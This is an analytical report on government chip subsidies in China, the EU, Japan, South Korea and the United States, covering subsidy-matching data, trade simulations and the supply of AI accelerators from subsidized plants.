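Intel announced its German fab in March 2022 and planned to make 1.5-nanometer chips there, more advanced than any then in production. Germany offered 10 billion euros. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a related packaging plant in Wrocław, Poland.

The evaluators cite an estimate that a chip plant costing 1 euro in Taiwan costs 1.45 euros in the EU. By that ratio, Intel's 30 billion euro fab in Magdeburg would have cost about 20.7 billion in Taiwan, and the German offer would have covered the whole 9.3 billion difference. This rough calculation ignores running costs, but it suggests that the size of the subsidy was not the main problem. Intel was losing money and had no committed customers for the plant. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, decided to add capacity only when there was demand.

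TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which also buy chips. The investment exceeds 10 billion euros, half of it German aid. The plant will make chips at 12 to 28 nanometers, mainly for cars and industry. The evaluators found it on schedule to begin production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029. It will add to European supply, but its processes are not advanced enough to make current AI accelerators.

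### A replacement for the Chips Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0, would repeal the 2023 European Chips Act. It would encourage buyers to pool their orders and let governments favor secure supplies in public purchasing. It would also extend the kind of aid available for fabs to chip design, materials, equipment and packaging, and speed up permits. The proposal went to the Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), and had not become law by early December 2026. In its own document titled *Chips Act 2.0*, the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of regional and local governments, was still asking for simpler procedures on December 2.

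Europeans disagree about whether to pursue AI chips. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to put them at the center of the new law. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* warns against concentrating on advanced chips, where Europe's capacities and needs don't match, and recommends building on existing strengths instead. The first Act's record on fabs supports that warning. But if AI chips make up more than 70 percent of the market by 2030, as the European Parliamentary Research Service reports, Europe has almost no chance of reaching a 20 percent share by value without them.

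### Rapidus and Kumamoto

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 percent in 1988 to 10 percent in 2019 (吳, 2026, *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*). Japan has since tried to recover by creating a new company to reach the leading edge and paying a foreign company to build proven technology in Japan.

The new company is Rapidus, founded in 2022. It is working with IBM to make 2-nanometer chips in Hokkaido and plans to start volume production between October 2027 and March 2028. 吳 puts the government's research support at about 2.354 trillion yen. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reported that the government also bought another 150 billion yen of shares in June 2026. That purchase brought its total support to 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

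Private investors have risked far less than the government. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's total share funding at about 425 billion yen. The government's total support minus its research support implies that it supplied roughly 250 billion yen of this, and private shareholders about 175 billion. On these figures, taxpayers have provided more than 90 percent of the company's research and share funding combined.

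Rapidus has a working 2-nanometer prototype and a pilot line, and *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is adding packaging. But in July 2026 it had no committed customer for large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October it announced agreements with 17 companies, including Synopsys and Infosys, to help customers design chips. An investment director told Reuters that this was not yet enough to prove the business viable (凤凰网, *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm*, 2026).

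One executive said in the same report that his company, which already uses TSMC, hesitates to move its orders to Rapidus because it fears it could not return if the project failed. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Rapidus might attract smaller customers who cannot get enough capacity from TSMC. A Japanese official said that nobody would know for ten years whether the project had succeeded. Rapidus does not plan to go public until around early 2032, so the government may have to keep funding it for years before private investors can judge the company.

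Japan's other approach, subsidizing TSMC, has produced chips sooner. The government promised TSMC and its partners, including Sony, up to 476 billion yen for a plant in Kumamoto, which began volume production in December 2024. The plant makes 12- to 28-nanometer chips for products such as cameras and cars. TSMC brought processes it had already used for years, and Sony was both an investor and a customer. The government promised up to 732 billion yen more for a second plant.

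### South Korea's tax credits and loans

South Korea's program mostly helps companies that were already leaders. In 2023 it raised the tax credit for chip investment to 15 percent for large companies and 25 percent for small ones, and in 2025 parliament added five percentage points to each. The government's 2024 package was worth 26 trillion won, including 17 trillion in loans, and the government enlarged it to 33 trillion won in 2025. These sums are much smaller than the 510 trillion won that companies said in 2021 they would invest over the decade, a figure that officials often announce alongside the public money.

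SK Hynix and Samsung now make most of the world's HBM, so South Korean plants directly supply memory for AI accelerators. It is hard to attribute this to the recent subsidies, because SK Hynix was already supplying HBM for AI processors before the 2023 increase, and the AI boom gave both companies a strong reason to expand. The credits may have sped up construction, but they probably also paid for plants that the companies would have built anyway.

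In 2022, the South Korean government set the harder goal of raising the country's share of the world market for chips other than memory from about 3 percent to 10 percent by 2030. Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) do not count toward that goal.

### Technology, money and customers

| Program | Target | Public support | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Big Fund and national plans | 70% domestic supply by 2025 | 687 billion yuan of fund capital, plus local money | Missed, though several large companies grew |
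| EU Chips Act | 20% of world output by 2030 | 3.3 billion euros from the EU, plus national aid | Heading for about 8% of capacity |
| Rapidus | Volume production by March 2028 | 2.6 trillion yen | Working prototype, few signs of large orders |
| TSMC, first Kumamoto fab | Production by end of 2024 | Up to 476 billion yen | Achieved |
| South Korea | 10% of non-memory chips by 2030 | Tax credits and a 33 trillion won package | Undecided, but leads in HBM |

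Only the first Kumamoto fab had clearly reached its target. That target was also the easiest, since a company can control when its plant opens. No government can control its share of the world market, so the EU could build everything it planned and still miss its 20 percent target because other regions were building too.

The size of the subsidy explains little of the difference. Rapidus has received more than five times the amount promised to the first Kumamoto fab, and Intel turned down twice the aid that Germany is giving the Dresden plant. Governments tend to offer the most money for the hardest projects, so this comparison does not show that larger subsidies work less well.

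Access to foreign technology explains more of the difference in results. The Kumamoto and Dresden plants use TSMC's established processes, while Chinese companies cannot buy the best lithography machines. But China missed its 2020 target before the 2022 export controls, and it spent some of its money badly.

Subsidized fabs seem to need committed customers as well as technology, though the evidence is only a few cases. The Kumamoto and Dresden fabs had customers among their owners before construction began. Technology was not enough for Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, which would have used Intel's own, and it has not yet been enough for Rapidus, which has IBM's help. The same explanation fits the United States, where TSMC sped up a fab because of AI demand and Intel delayed one for lack of customers. The proposed Chinese data centers could therefore matter, because they would guarantee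 sales that Rapidus and Intel's German fab never had.

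## Data on whether one country's subsidies prompt another's

China's Big Fund came first, followed by the US CHIPS Act and then the EU Chips Act. The order suggests subsidy following, in which one government subsidizes a product soon after another does. If governments follow because they fear a rival, the first subsidy leads to more capacity than it pays for, some of it in the rival bloc. If they were all reacting to the same chip shortage, each might have subsidized fabs even if the others had not. Researchers can count how often one subsidy follows another, but working out why is much harder.

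### What Global Trade Alert records

Most of the evidence comes from Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project that the trade economist Simon Evenett helped to build. Since November 2008 its staff have recorded government measures that change how foreign companies fare against domestic ones. They include a measure if a government took it alone rather than under a trade agreement, it is in force or has a fixed start date, and it is likely to have a noticeable effect on trade or investment. *Corporate Subsidies & Global Trade Rules* (Evenett, 2025) reports that the database holds more than 75,000 measures, and that over 43,000 of its entries concern subsidies to companies.

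The project also built a narrower database of industrial policy with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026), the database covers strategies, regulations and awards to single companies, and tags those that affect strategic products such as semiconductors. Staff identify a government's motive from official documents, but for earlier years a language model inferred it from descriptions of the policy.

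Local governments, development banks and state investment funds often publish incomplete information about their subsidies, and implicit subsidies never appear as payments. The data therefore omit much of China's local support for chips. They also omit subsidies that began before November 2008, and recent ones can take months to appear.

Most studies of how countries respond to each other's subsidies count the number of subsidy measures rather than their value, so a $6 billion grant and a $6 million grant count equally. They match products by six-digit customs codes, and one code covers all processors and controllers. An American grant for leading-edge logic and a Chinese grant for car microcontrollers could therefore count as subsidies to the same product.

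### How often one subsidy comes after another

*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, a 2024 IMF working paper by Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, examines how often a subsidy by China, the EU or the United States was followed within a year by a subsidy for the same product from one of the other two. On average, the chance was 73.8 percent, based on measures from 2021 to 2023. Evenett's 2025 slides repeat the analysis with data from 2018 onward.

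| First to subsidize | Follower | Matched within a year, 2021–2023 | Matched within a year, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | EU | 93% | 92% |
| China | United States | 82% | 72% |
| EU | China | 66% | 85% |
| EU | United States | 72% | 73% |
| United States | China | 55% | 81% |
| United States | EU | 74% | 79% |

China's rate of matching American subsidies varied widely by period, from 55 percent in the first set of data to 81 percent in the second. The EU's rates may be high partly because the database records measures by individual member states as well as by the EU itself, which gives Europe many more chances to match a subsidy.

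A January 2026 update, *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026), covered the same three economies over a longer period. It found that between a third and two-thirds of their subsidies from 2009 to 2016 came within twelve months of a rival's subsidy to the same product. The share rose in 2017 to 2019, and after 2020 it was often above 60 to 80 percent, especially when China or the United States had subsidized the product first.

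These percentages look similar to the IMF paper's but measure something different. Evenett and colleagues measured the share of the first government's subsidies that a rival matched within a year, while Martín Espejo measured the share of the follower's subsidies that came after a rival's. Suppose China subsidizes a product every month for three years and the United States subsidizes it once, at the end. By Martín Espejo's measure, 100 percent of American subsidies followed a Chinese one, but by the IMF paper's measure, the United States matched only a third of China's.

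### Reaction, coincidence or common cause

Governments subsidize some products so often that their subsidies will overlap even if nobody is reacting. Suppose that six in ten Chinese subsidies go to products that the United States subsidizes every month, and the rest go to products that it subsidizes at random, about once every three years. Even if American officials ignored China, they would match 66 percent of its subsidies within six months, 71 percent within a year and 79 percent within two years. The averages in the IMF paper work out to about 63, 74 and 81 percent. This hypothetical example shows that matching rates this high can arise without any reaction.

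Record-keeping can add to the overlap. Global Trade Alert's *Government subsidies for listed company Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited in year 2020* lists $63 million for a Chinese foundry and dates it January 1, 2020. Separate entries list $120 million for 2021 and $110 million for 2022, each dated January 1 of that year. If researchers count each entry as a new subsidy, any American subsidy for the same product in 2020 or 2021 will appear to prompt a Chinese one the next January. The January 1 date also doesn't show when the money arrived, so a November grant could appear to come before an American award made that June.

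The pandemic is an obvious common cause of the rise since 2020. The IMF's *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (2026) traces the recent acceleration to the start of the pandemic, and puts the number of measures introduced in 2025 at 2.5 times the pre-pandemic average. The chip shortage and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also affected many governments at once. More subsidies aimed at fewer products will overlap more often. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Subsidising the Chokepoint*, found that the share of subsidy measures covering advanced or dual-use technology rose from 33 percent in 2009–2016 to 76 percent in 2025–2026 in the US, and from 50 to 70 percent in the EU.

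Some researchers see retaliation in the data. Evenett et al. (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, conclude that geopolitical risk and tit-for-tat have played a greater role since 2020. In a regression in the 2024 IMF paper, governments took more measures in 2023 on products that other governments had targeted the year before. This held after the researchers controlled for differences between countries, between broad industries and in existing export strength, but they could not control for lasting differences between individual products. If every government cares about chips, chips will attract many measures in both years, and the regression will show a link even if no government reacted to another.

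Allies also seem to follow each other about as often as rivals do. In the 2021–2023 data, the EU and the United States matched 73 percent of each other's subsidies, while the four pairs that include China averaged 74 percent. The gap is wider in the data from 2018, at 76 versus 82.5 percent. If countries matched subsidies mainly out of fear of a geopolitical rival, the difference would probably be larger. Commercial competition fits the figures better, since European and American companies compete for the same customers and plants.

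A useful test would compare how often a government subsidized a product in the year before a rival's subsidy and in the year after it. If it did so just as often beforehand, it probably wasn't reacting to the rival. Researchers would also have to rule out a worldwide shock that prompted both subsidies. They could do this by finding subsidies that one government introduced for domestic reasons. Elections may have prompted some of these, because Evenett and colleagues found that governments with an election in the same year or the next took more industrial policy measures. If rivals then subsidized those products more than comparable ones, a worldwide shock would be an unlikely explanation. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 update includes these comparisons. In his slides, Evenett calls the sequence of decisions suspicious and adds that it "needs more analysis".

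The twelve-month limit may also exclude real reactions. The EU Chips Act took effect 13 months after President Biden signed the American law. China was already directing 85 percent of its subsidy measures at strategic technology between 2009 and 2016, so the later American shift could be a response to China that was too slow to appear in a one-year count. Some countries probably do respond deliberately to others' subsidies, but the published rates are better read as an upper limit on quick reactions than as an estimate of them.

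### What the subsidies do to trade

In the July 2026 IMF working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma studied what happens to trade once subsidies are in place. They first estimated government spending. In data from 2023 and 2024, each additional subsidy measure was associated with about $36 million more in subsidies a year, and they applied this figure to the number of measures in earlier years. By this estimate, subsidies from 2015 to 2023 averaged 1.8 percent of the value added by goods industries in China, 1.3 percent in the United States and 0.6 percent in the EU.

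They then put the changes in subsidies over that period into a model of world trade with ten large subsidizers, the rest of the world and 20 sectors. In the model, a subsidy lowers prices directly and draws workers into the subsidized sector. Manufacturers become more productive as their sector grows, which lowers prices further.

If only China changes its subsidies, its strategic-sector exports rise by about 12 percent and its imports fall by 8 percent. If only the EU or only the United States does so, its own strategic exports rise by about 2 percent. China gains more partly because its subsidies grew fastest in sectors such as electronics, where larger-scale production brings large productivity gains. American and European subsidies also grew strongly in agriculture and mineral products.

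In the simulation, when every country changes its subsidies at once, China's share of world strategic exports rises from 27 to 29 percent. Its electronics exports grow by around 20 percent, while those of the EU and the United States fall by up to 7 percent. Real wages rise on average, but the subsidies cost taxpayers more than workers gain, so world real income falls. In Hashimzade and Sun's theoretical model, rival subsidies can benefit both countries, but that model depends on network effects that the simulation leaves out.

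How much China gains depends heavily on how much productivity grows with a sector's size. When every country subsidizes, China's strategic exports rise by only 5 percent if productivity does not grow with sector size, and by more than 40 percent under another published set of estimates. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than the 12 percent figure.

The results describe the long run, after workers have moved freely between sectors, and the model does not specify how many years that takes. Governments in the model don't respond to each other, so it cannot show whether one country's subsidy causes another's. The sectors are also broad. A sector counts as strategic if it contains at least one product on a US government list of advanced technology, and electronics combines chips with finished products such as phones. Electronics exports could therefore rise 20 percent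 without any increase in AI accelerator exports.

Rotunno and colleagues measure welfare by real income, so they count a safer supply of chips as a benefit only if it raises real income. A government could accept their result and still think the subsidies worthwhile. Rotunno and colleagues also leave out any danger from AI.

The simulation is a poor guide to the CHIPS Act in particular. Its data end in 2023, before the US Commerce Department made nearly all its chip awards, and it excludes tax credits and loans. Leaving these out probably understates China's support too. According to the South China Morning Post, an OECD study of company accounts that counted tax concessions and cheap borrowing found that subsidies came to nearly 2.5 percent of Chinese companies' revenue, compared with 0.9 percent in North America. The OECD attributed almost 60 percent of Chinese companies' gains in world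 market share between 2005 and 2023 to subsidies.

### Tariffs in reply

Governments can also respond to foreign subsidies by restricting imports. *The Architecture of Defensive Responses* (Martín Espejo, 2025) examines subsidies from 2017 to 2025. American tariffs followed 21 percent of Chinese subsidies within six months and 44 percent within two years. EU tariffs followed 30 percent of Chinese subsidies within two years. China raised tariffs after 42 percent of American subsidies and 16 percent of European ones.

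Coincidence is an even bigger problem here, because a broad tariff covers thousands of products and so looks like a response to every recent subsidy for any of them. The United States raised tariffs on most trading partners and sectors in 2025. Rickard (2025) argues in *Tariffs versus Subsidies* that those tariffs were not part of a carefully designed industrial strategy, and that the administration was turning away from subsidies at the same time.

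Martín Espejo (2025), *Substitution or Reinforcement?*, uses a regression and finds that only import barriers, mostly administrative restrictions that governments can impose quickly, became significantly more likely in the year after a foreign subsidy. Tariffs and formal trade-defense cases, in which a government investigates unfairly cheap or subsidized imports, did not. Governments opened more trade-defense cases in sectors they were already subsidizing.

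The best evidence of retaliation comes from company-level data. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, matched Chinese company records from 2000 to 2016 with foreign trade-defense cases. They compared companies within the same investigation, which makes a worldwide shock a less likely explanation for their results. An increase of one percentage point in a company's subsidy relative to its output raised its expected duty by 0.16 percentage points. For companies that received their own duty rate after an investigation, the increase was about 2 percentage points.

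Those duties cancelled a fifth to a quarter of the benefit. The same one-point rise in subsidy increased a company's revenue over five years by 1.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent without the duties. Some of these duties are meant to offset subsidies, so they are evidence of trade law working as intended more than of governments competing. The data also end before the main American controls on chips.

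Bernard, Li and Zu (2025) found in *How China Responded to the Trade War* that Chinese national and local authorities used subsidies and public purchasing to cushion the effect of tariffs. A Chinese subsidy that follows an American one may therefore be a response to an American tariff.

In the IMF simulation, adding the tariffs in force in March 2026 turns China's gain in strategic exports into a 4 percent loss. American exports in those sectors also fall, and world real income is 0.3 percent lower than it would be with neither the subsidies nor the tariffs.

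### Subsidy races and AI races

Governments can match each other's chip subsidies without racing to build AI, since they have other reasons to want chips. From 2020 to 2022, the United States cited national security or geopolitics for more than a third of the measures for which it stated a motive, and the share rose afterward. But the motive categories do not distinguish fear of depending on foreign chips from fear that a rival will build more powerful AI first.

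Similar matching occurs in industries that have little to do with AI. Evenett and Martín Espejo (2024), in *Carbon Copies?*, studied 3,209 subsidies for low-carbon products such as those used in clean energy. After almost every Chinese or American subsidy, the EU subsidized the same product within two years. They ask whether this could be a coincidence and what evidence would show that. Whatever the cause, frequent matching in chips is weak evidence of an AI race if governments do much the same with clean energy.

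An AI race could also happen without a subsidy race, because developers can use private money to buy accelerators from existing plants. But matched subsidies can increase the chip-making capacity of both blocs for years. Martín Espejo found that nearly all subsidies were still in force a year after they began, whereas import restrictions were more likely to lapse. Governments that start matching each other's subsidies out of fear may therefore keep paying for fabs after the fear has passed.

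## Production data: how much AI computing power comes from subsidized plants

Some subsidized plants already make chips for AI accelerators, but a TSMC fab in Arizona may only replace one the company would have built in Taiwan. The computing power that comes from subsidized plants and the amount the subsidies added therefore need separate estimates.

Chipmakers rarely publish their output by plant or customer. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose researchers infer chip volumes from company revenue, wafer prices and analysts' figures. These estimates are precise enough to show a twentyfold difference in computing power produced by two countries, but not a difference of a few percent. To compare different chips, the researchers count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022.

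### The scarcest part limits output

Every accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many accelerators companies can finish. If suppliers can provide enough logic for 100 accelerators, memory for 60 and packaging for 80, companies can finish 60. A subsidy that raises logic output by 20 percent adds no accelerators, because there is no memory for the extra processors. Raising memory output by 20 percent adds 12. Raising it by 50 percent would provide enough memory for 90 accelerators, but companies could finish only 80 because of the limit on packaging.

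Advanced packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, the four largest American accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then roughly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit. The HBM shortage will probably last through 2027. Packaging is still somewhat short, but TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce projection that the shortfall will shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026.

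Advanced logic was much easier to get than advanced packaging or HBM. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Accelerator designers who wanted more could outbid phone makers for it, so a new logic fab probably added few accelerators in that period.

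Spare capacity for making logic chips is disappearing. All four designers are moving their accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of that process's output in 2027. The designers would then have few phone makers left to outbid for capacity, so an extra 3-nanometer fab could directly increase accelerator output, provided there is enough memory.

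The example assumes that every accelerator needs the same amount of each part, but designers can use less of whatever is scarce. Huawei makes one accelerator with slower memory instead of HBM, and Nvidia is reportedly considering versions of a future chip with much less memory. Extra logic can therefore add some compute during a memory shortage, but less than extra memory would.

### What the concentration index shows

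Akimitsu's index of how concentrated each step is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, has a simple formula, in which each s is one company's share of the market as a fraction:

HHI = 10,000 × (s1² + s2² + s3² + …)

TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging for accelerators, which contributes about 8,100 points (10,000 × 0.9²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

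| Step | Index, July 2026 | Equal-sized companies | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML, 100% |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC, 90% |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | Largest of three companies, about 57% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Three largest companies, 63% |

Akimitsu counts only the companies that a source lists by name, so the true scores may be slightly higher. The score for cloud computing is less direct than the others because it uses revenue instead of installed compute.

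The index measures how few alternatives a buyer has, not how scarce a part is. Packaging scores almost twice as high as HBM, but HBM has been scarcer since 2025. A government that used the index to decide where to spend would therefore risk subsidizing a part that was not limiting production.

The index measures concentration among companies, so a TSMC packaging plant in Arizona would leave the packaging score at 8,100. The plant would still make the supply safer, because Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic and a war or blockade there could stop production. Only a subsidy that helps a competitor can lower the score. If Amkor won 10 percent of the market and TSMC's share fell to 80 percent, the score would drop to about 6,500, still more than three times the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

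### What Arizona makes for AI

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix. In October 2025 the fab was increasing production of wafers for Blackwell, Nvidia's accelerator generation at the time (Marquez 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*). By July 2026 it had made some of the first American-made processors for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*.

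Estimates of the Arizona fab's size differ by a factor of two. Wccftech cites an analyst who put output at 15,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected it to peak at 24,000. NetNewsLedger's *TSMC Arizona Positions Phoenix as Semiconductor Hub* gives a capacity of 30,000. At 15,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, the fab would make 180,000 to 360,000 a year. World output of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers was 3.2 to 3.5 million in the year to August 2025, so the fab's share would be roughly 5 to 11 percent. Its share is probably a little lower now, because world output has grown.

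Much of this capacity goes to phones. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields 500 to 700 good chips, a plausible range for phone-sized processors, Apple needs 12,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. That would be at least 40 percent of even the highest estimate of the fab's capacity. AMD also uses the Arizona site, but the products AMD (2026) names there are server processors, not accelerators.

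Nobody outside these companies knows how many wafers Nvidia gets. If it gets a third, the fab makes 60,000 to 120,000 wafers of accelerator logic a year. The four designers used about 400,000 such wafers in 2025, so a subsidized American plant may already supply logic equal to 15 to 30 percent of that year's total. Its share of the larger 2026 total would be lower. But the plant has probably added very few accelerators to the total, because designers could have bought the same logic in Taiwan.

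TSMC's production in Arizona may indirectly increase the supply of AI accelerators. TrendForce reports that TSMC is converting part of its 5-nanometer capacity to 3 nanometers, and making 4-nanometer chips in Arizona may free more lines in Taiwan for conversion. This could ease the coming shortage of 3-nanometer wafers, though there is no public estimate of how much.

TSMC's official plan for Arizona has grown to $265 billion, and construction there has sped up. The table lists the expected volume production dates for the American plants that matter most for accelerators.

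| Plant | Part | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm logic | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm logic | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm logic | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Leading-edge logic | No date |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned opening by 2029 |

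Installing equipment takes much of the time after the building is complete. TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the equipment would start arriving only in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline for starting construction under the US tax credit.

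### Packaging and memory

American subsidies have not yet brought production of the scarcer parts of an accelerator to the United States. Blackwell processors made in Arizona are still packaged in Taiwan, where TSMC is also carrying out its largest packaging expansion. The company is turning Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*).

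Most of Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. SK Hynix's American project, a nearly $4 billion plant in Indiana, will package memory for AI, but the memory chips would presumably still come from South Korea. South Korea gives its chipmakers large tax credits, so accelerators contain memory from subsidized plants, though the American subsidy program has contributed almost none of it.

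### Chinese accelerators and their memory

Huawei is China's largest designer of accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. The foundry SMIC makes most of the processors in them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The market research firm IDC put the 2025 figure at about 812,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026.

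Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, cites a lower estimate of at most 1.6 million dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into a chip. That would be enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's main accelerators, which use two processor dies each. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has admitted it cannot meet demand.

Most of the shortage comes from a lack of memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls ended the trade, and they have smuggled in more since. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by type of memory. The last column is a rough conversion to H100s that counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

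| Accelerator | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent even at the high end of the estimate. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software gets more work out of each chip.

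Only 16 percent of Huawei's accelerators contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the main Chinese producer, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But other Chinese companies will compete with Huawei for this memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

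By then weak processors would be holding Huawei back almost as much as the memory shortage. SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, and its most advanced process packs about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei used smaller processor dies in the Ascend 950 than in its predecessor, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Huawei can connect thousands of weak accelerators into one system, which makes up for some of the difference.

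Comparing processing speed alone understates China's position for some uses, because running a trained model often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data. By that measure, an Ascend line with only Chinese HBM would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028, compared with 1 percent by processing speed.

### How much of China's AI compute is Chinese

China seems to supply a large part of its own AI accelerators, based on sales figures. Chinese companies sold 1.65 million, or 41 percent, of the about 4 million accelerator cards that IDC counted as shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia sold 55 percent. Park cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Huawei will have about 50 percent of the market in 2026 and Nvidia 8 percent. Huawei's chief, Eric Xu, says the company's Ascend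 chips have already overtaken Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)).

These figures group chips by seller, not by manufacturer. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. Much of the "Chinese" share in 2025 therefore came from chips designed in China but manufactured by foreign companies.

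The sales figures also don't adjust for differences in chips' computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips provided 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 910Cs from 2025 would account for roughly a quarter of that total, and few of those chips contained only Chinese parts.

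The share made in China is rising quickly from this low base. In 2026 the two kinds of Ascend chip that use Chinese memory should add about 500,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute China had accumulated from all sources by the end of 2025. SMIC probably also made many of the processors that Huawei paired with foreign memory, but that supply will end when the stockpile runs out.

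Data centers provide a check on these estimates. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Public money and private money

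Private AI spending in 2026 is far larger than any chip subsidy. Microsoft alone expected to invest $190 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). That is almost five times the $39 billion that Congress set aside for American chip manufacturers in 2022, and nearly twice the combined registered capital of all three phases of China's Big Fund.

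The Commerce Department had made $30.7 billion in awards by January 2025, spread over about nine years, which comes to a little over $3 billion a year. Microsoft's spending is more than 50 times that. About $25 billion of Microsoft's total reflects higher component prices, so one company's extra cost for the same parts was close to the total of the American awards.

This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Microsoft's total includes buildings, power equipment and accelerators that it will replace within a few years, while a fab can make chips for decades. The American figure also leaves out the tax credit. A closer comparison is the $52 billion that the four American designers spent on accelerator components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. That one year of spending is still more than the whole American grant budget.

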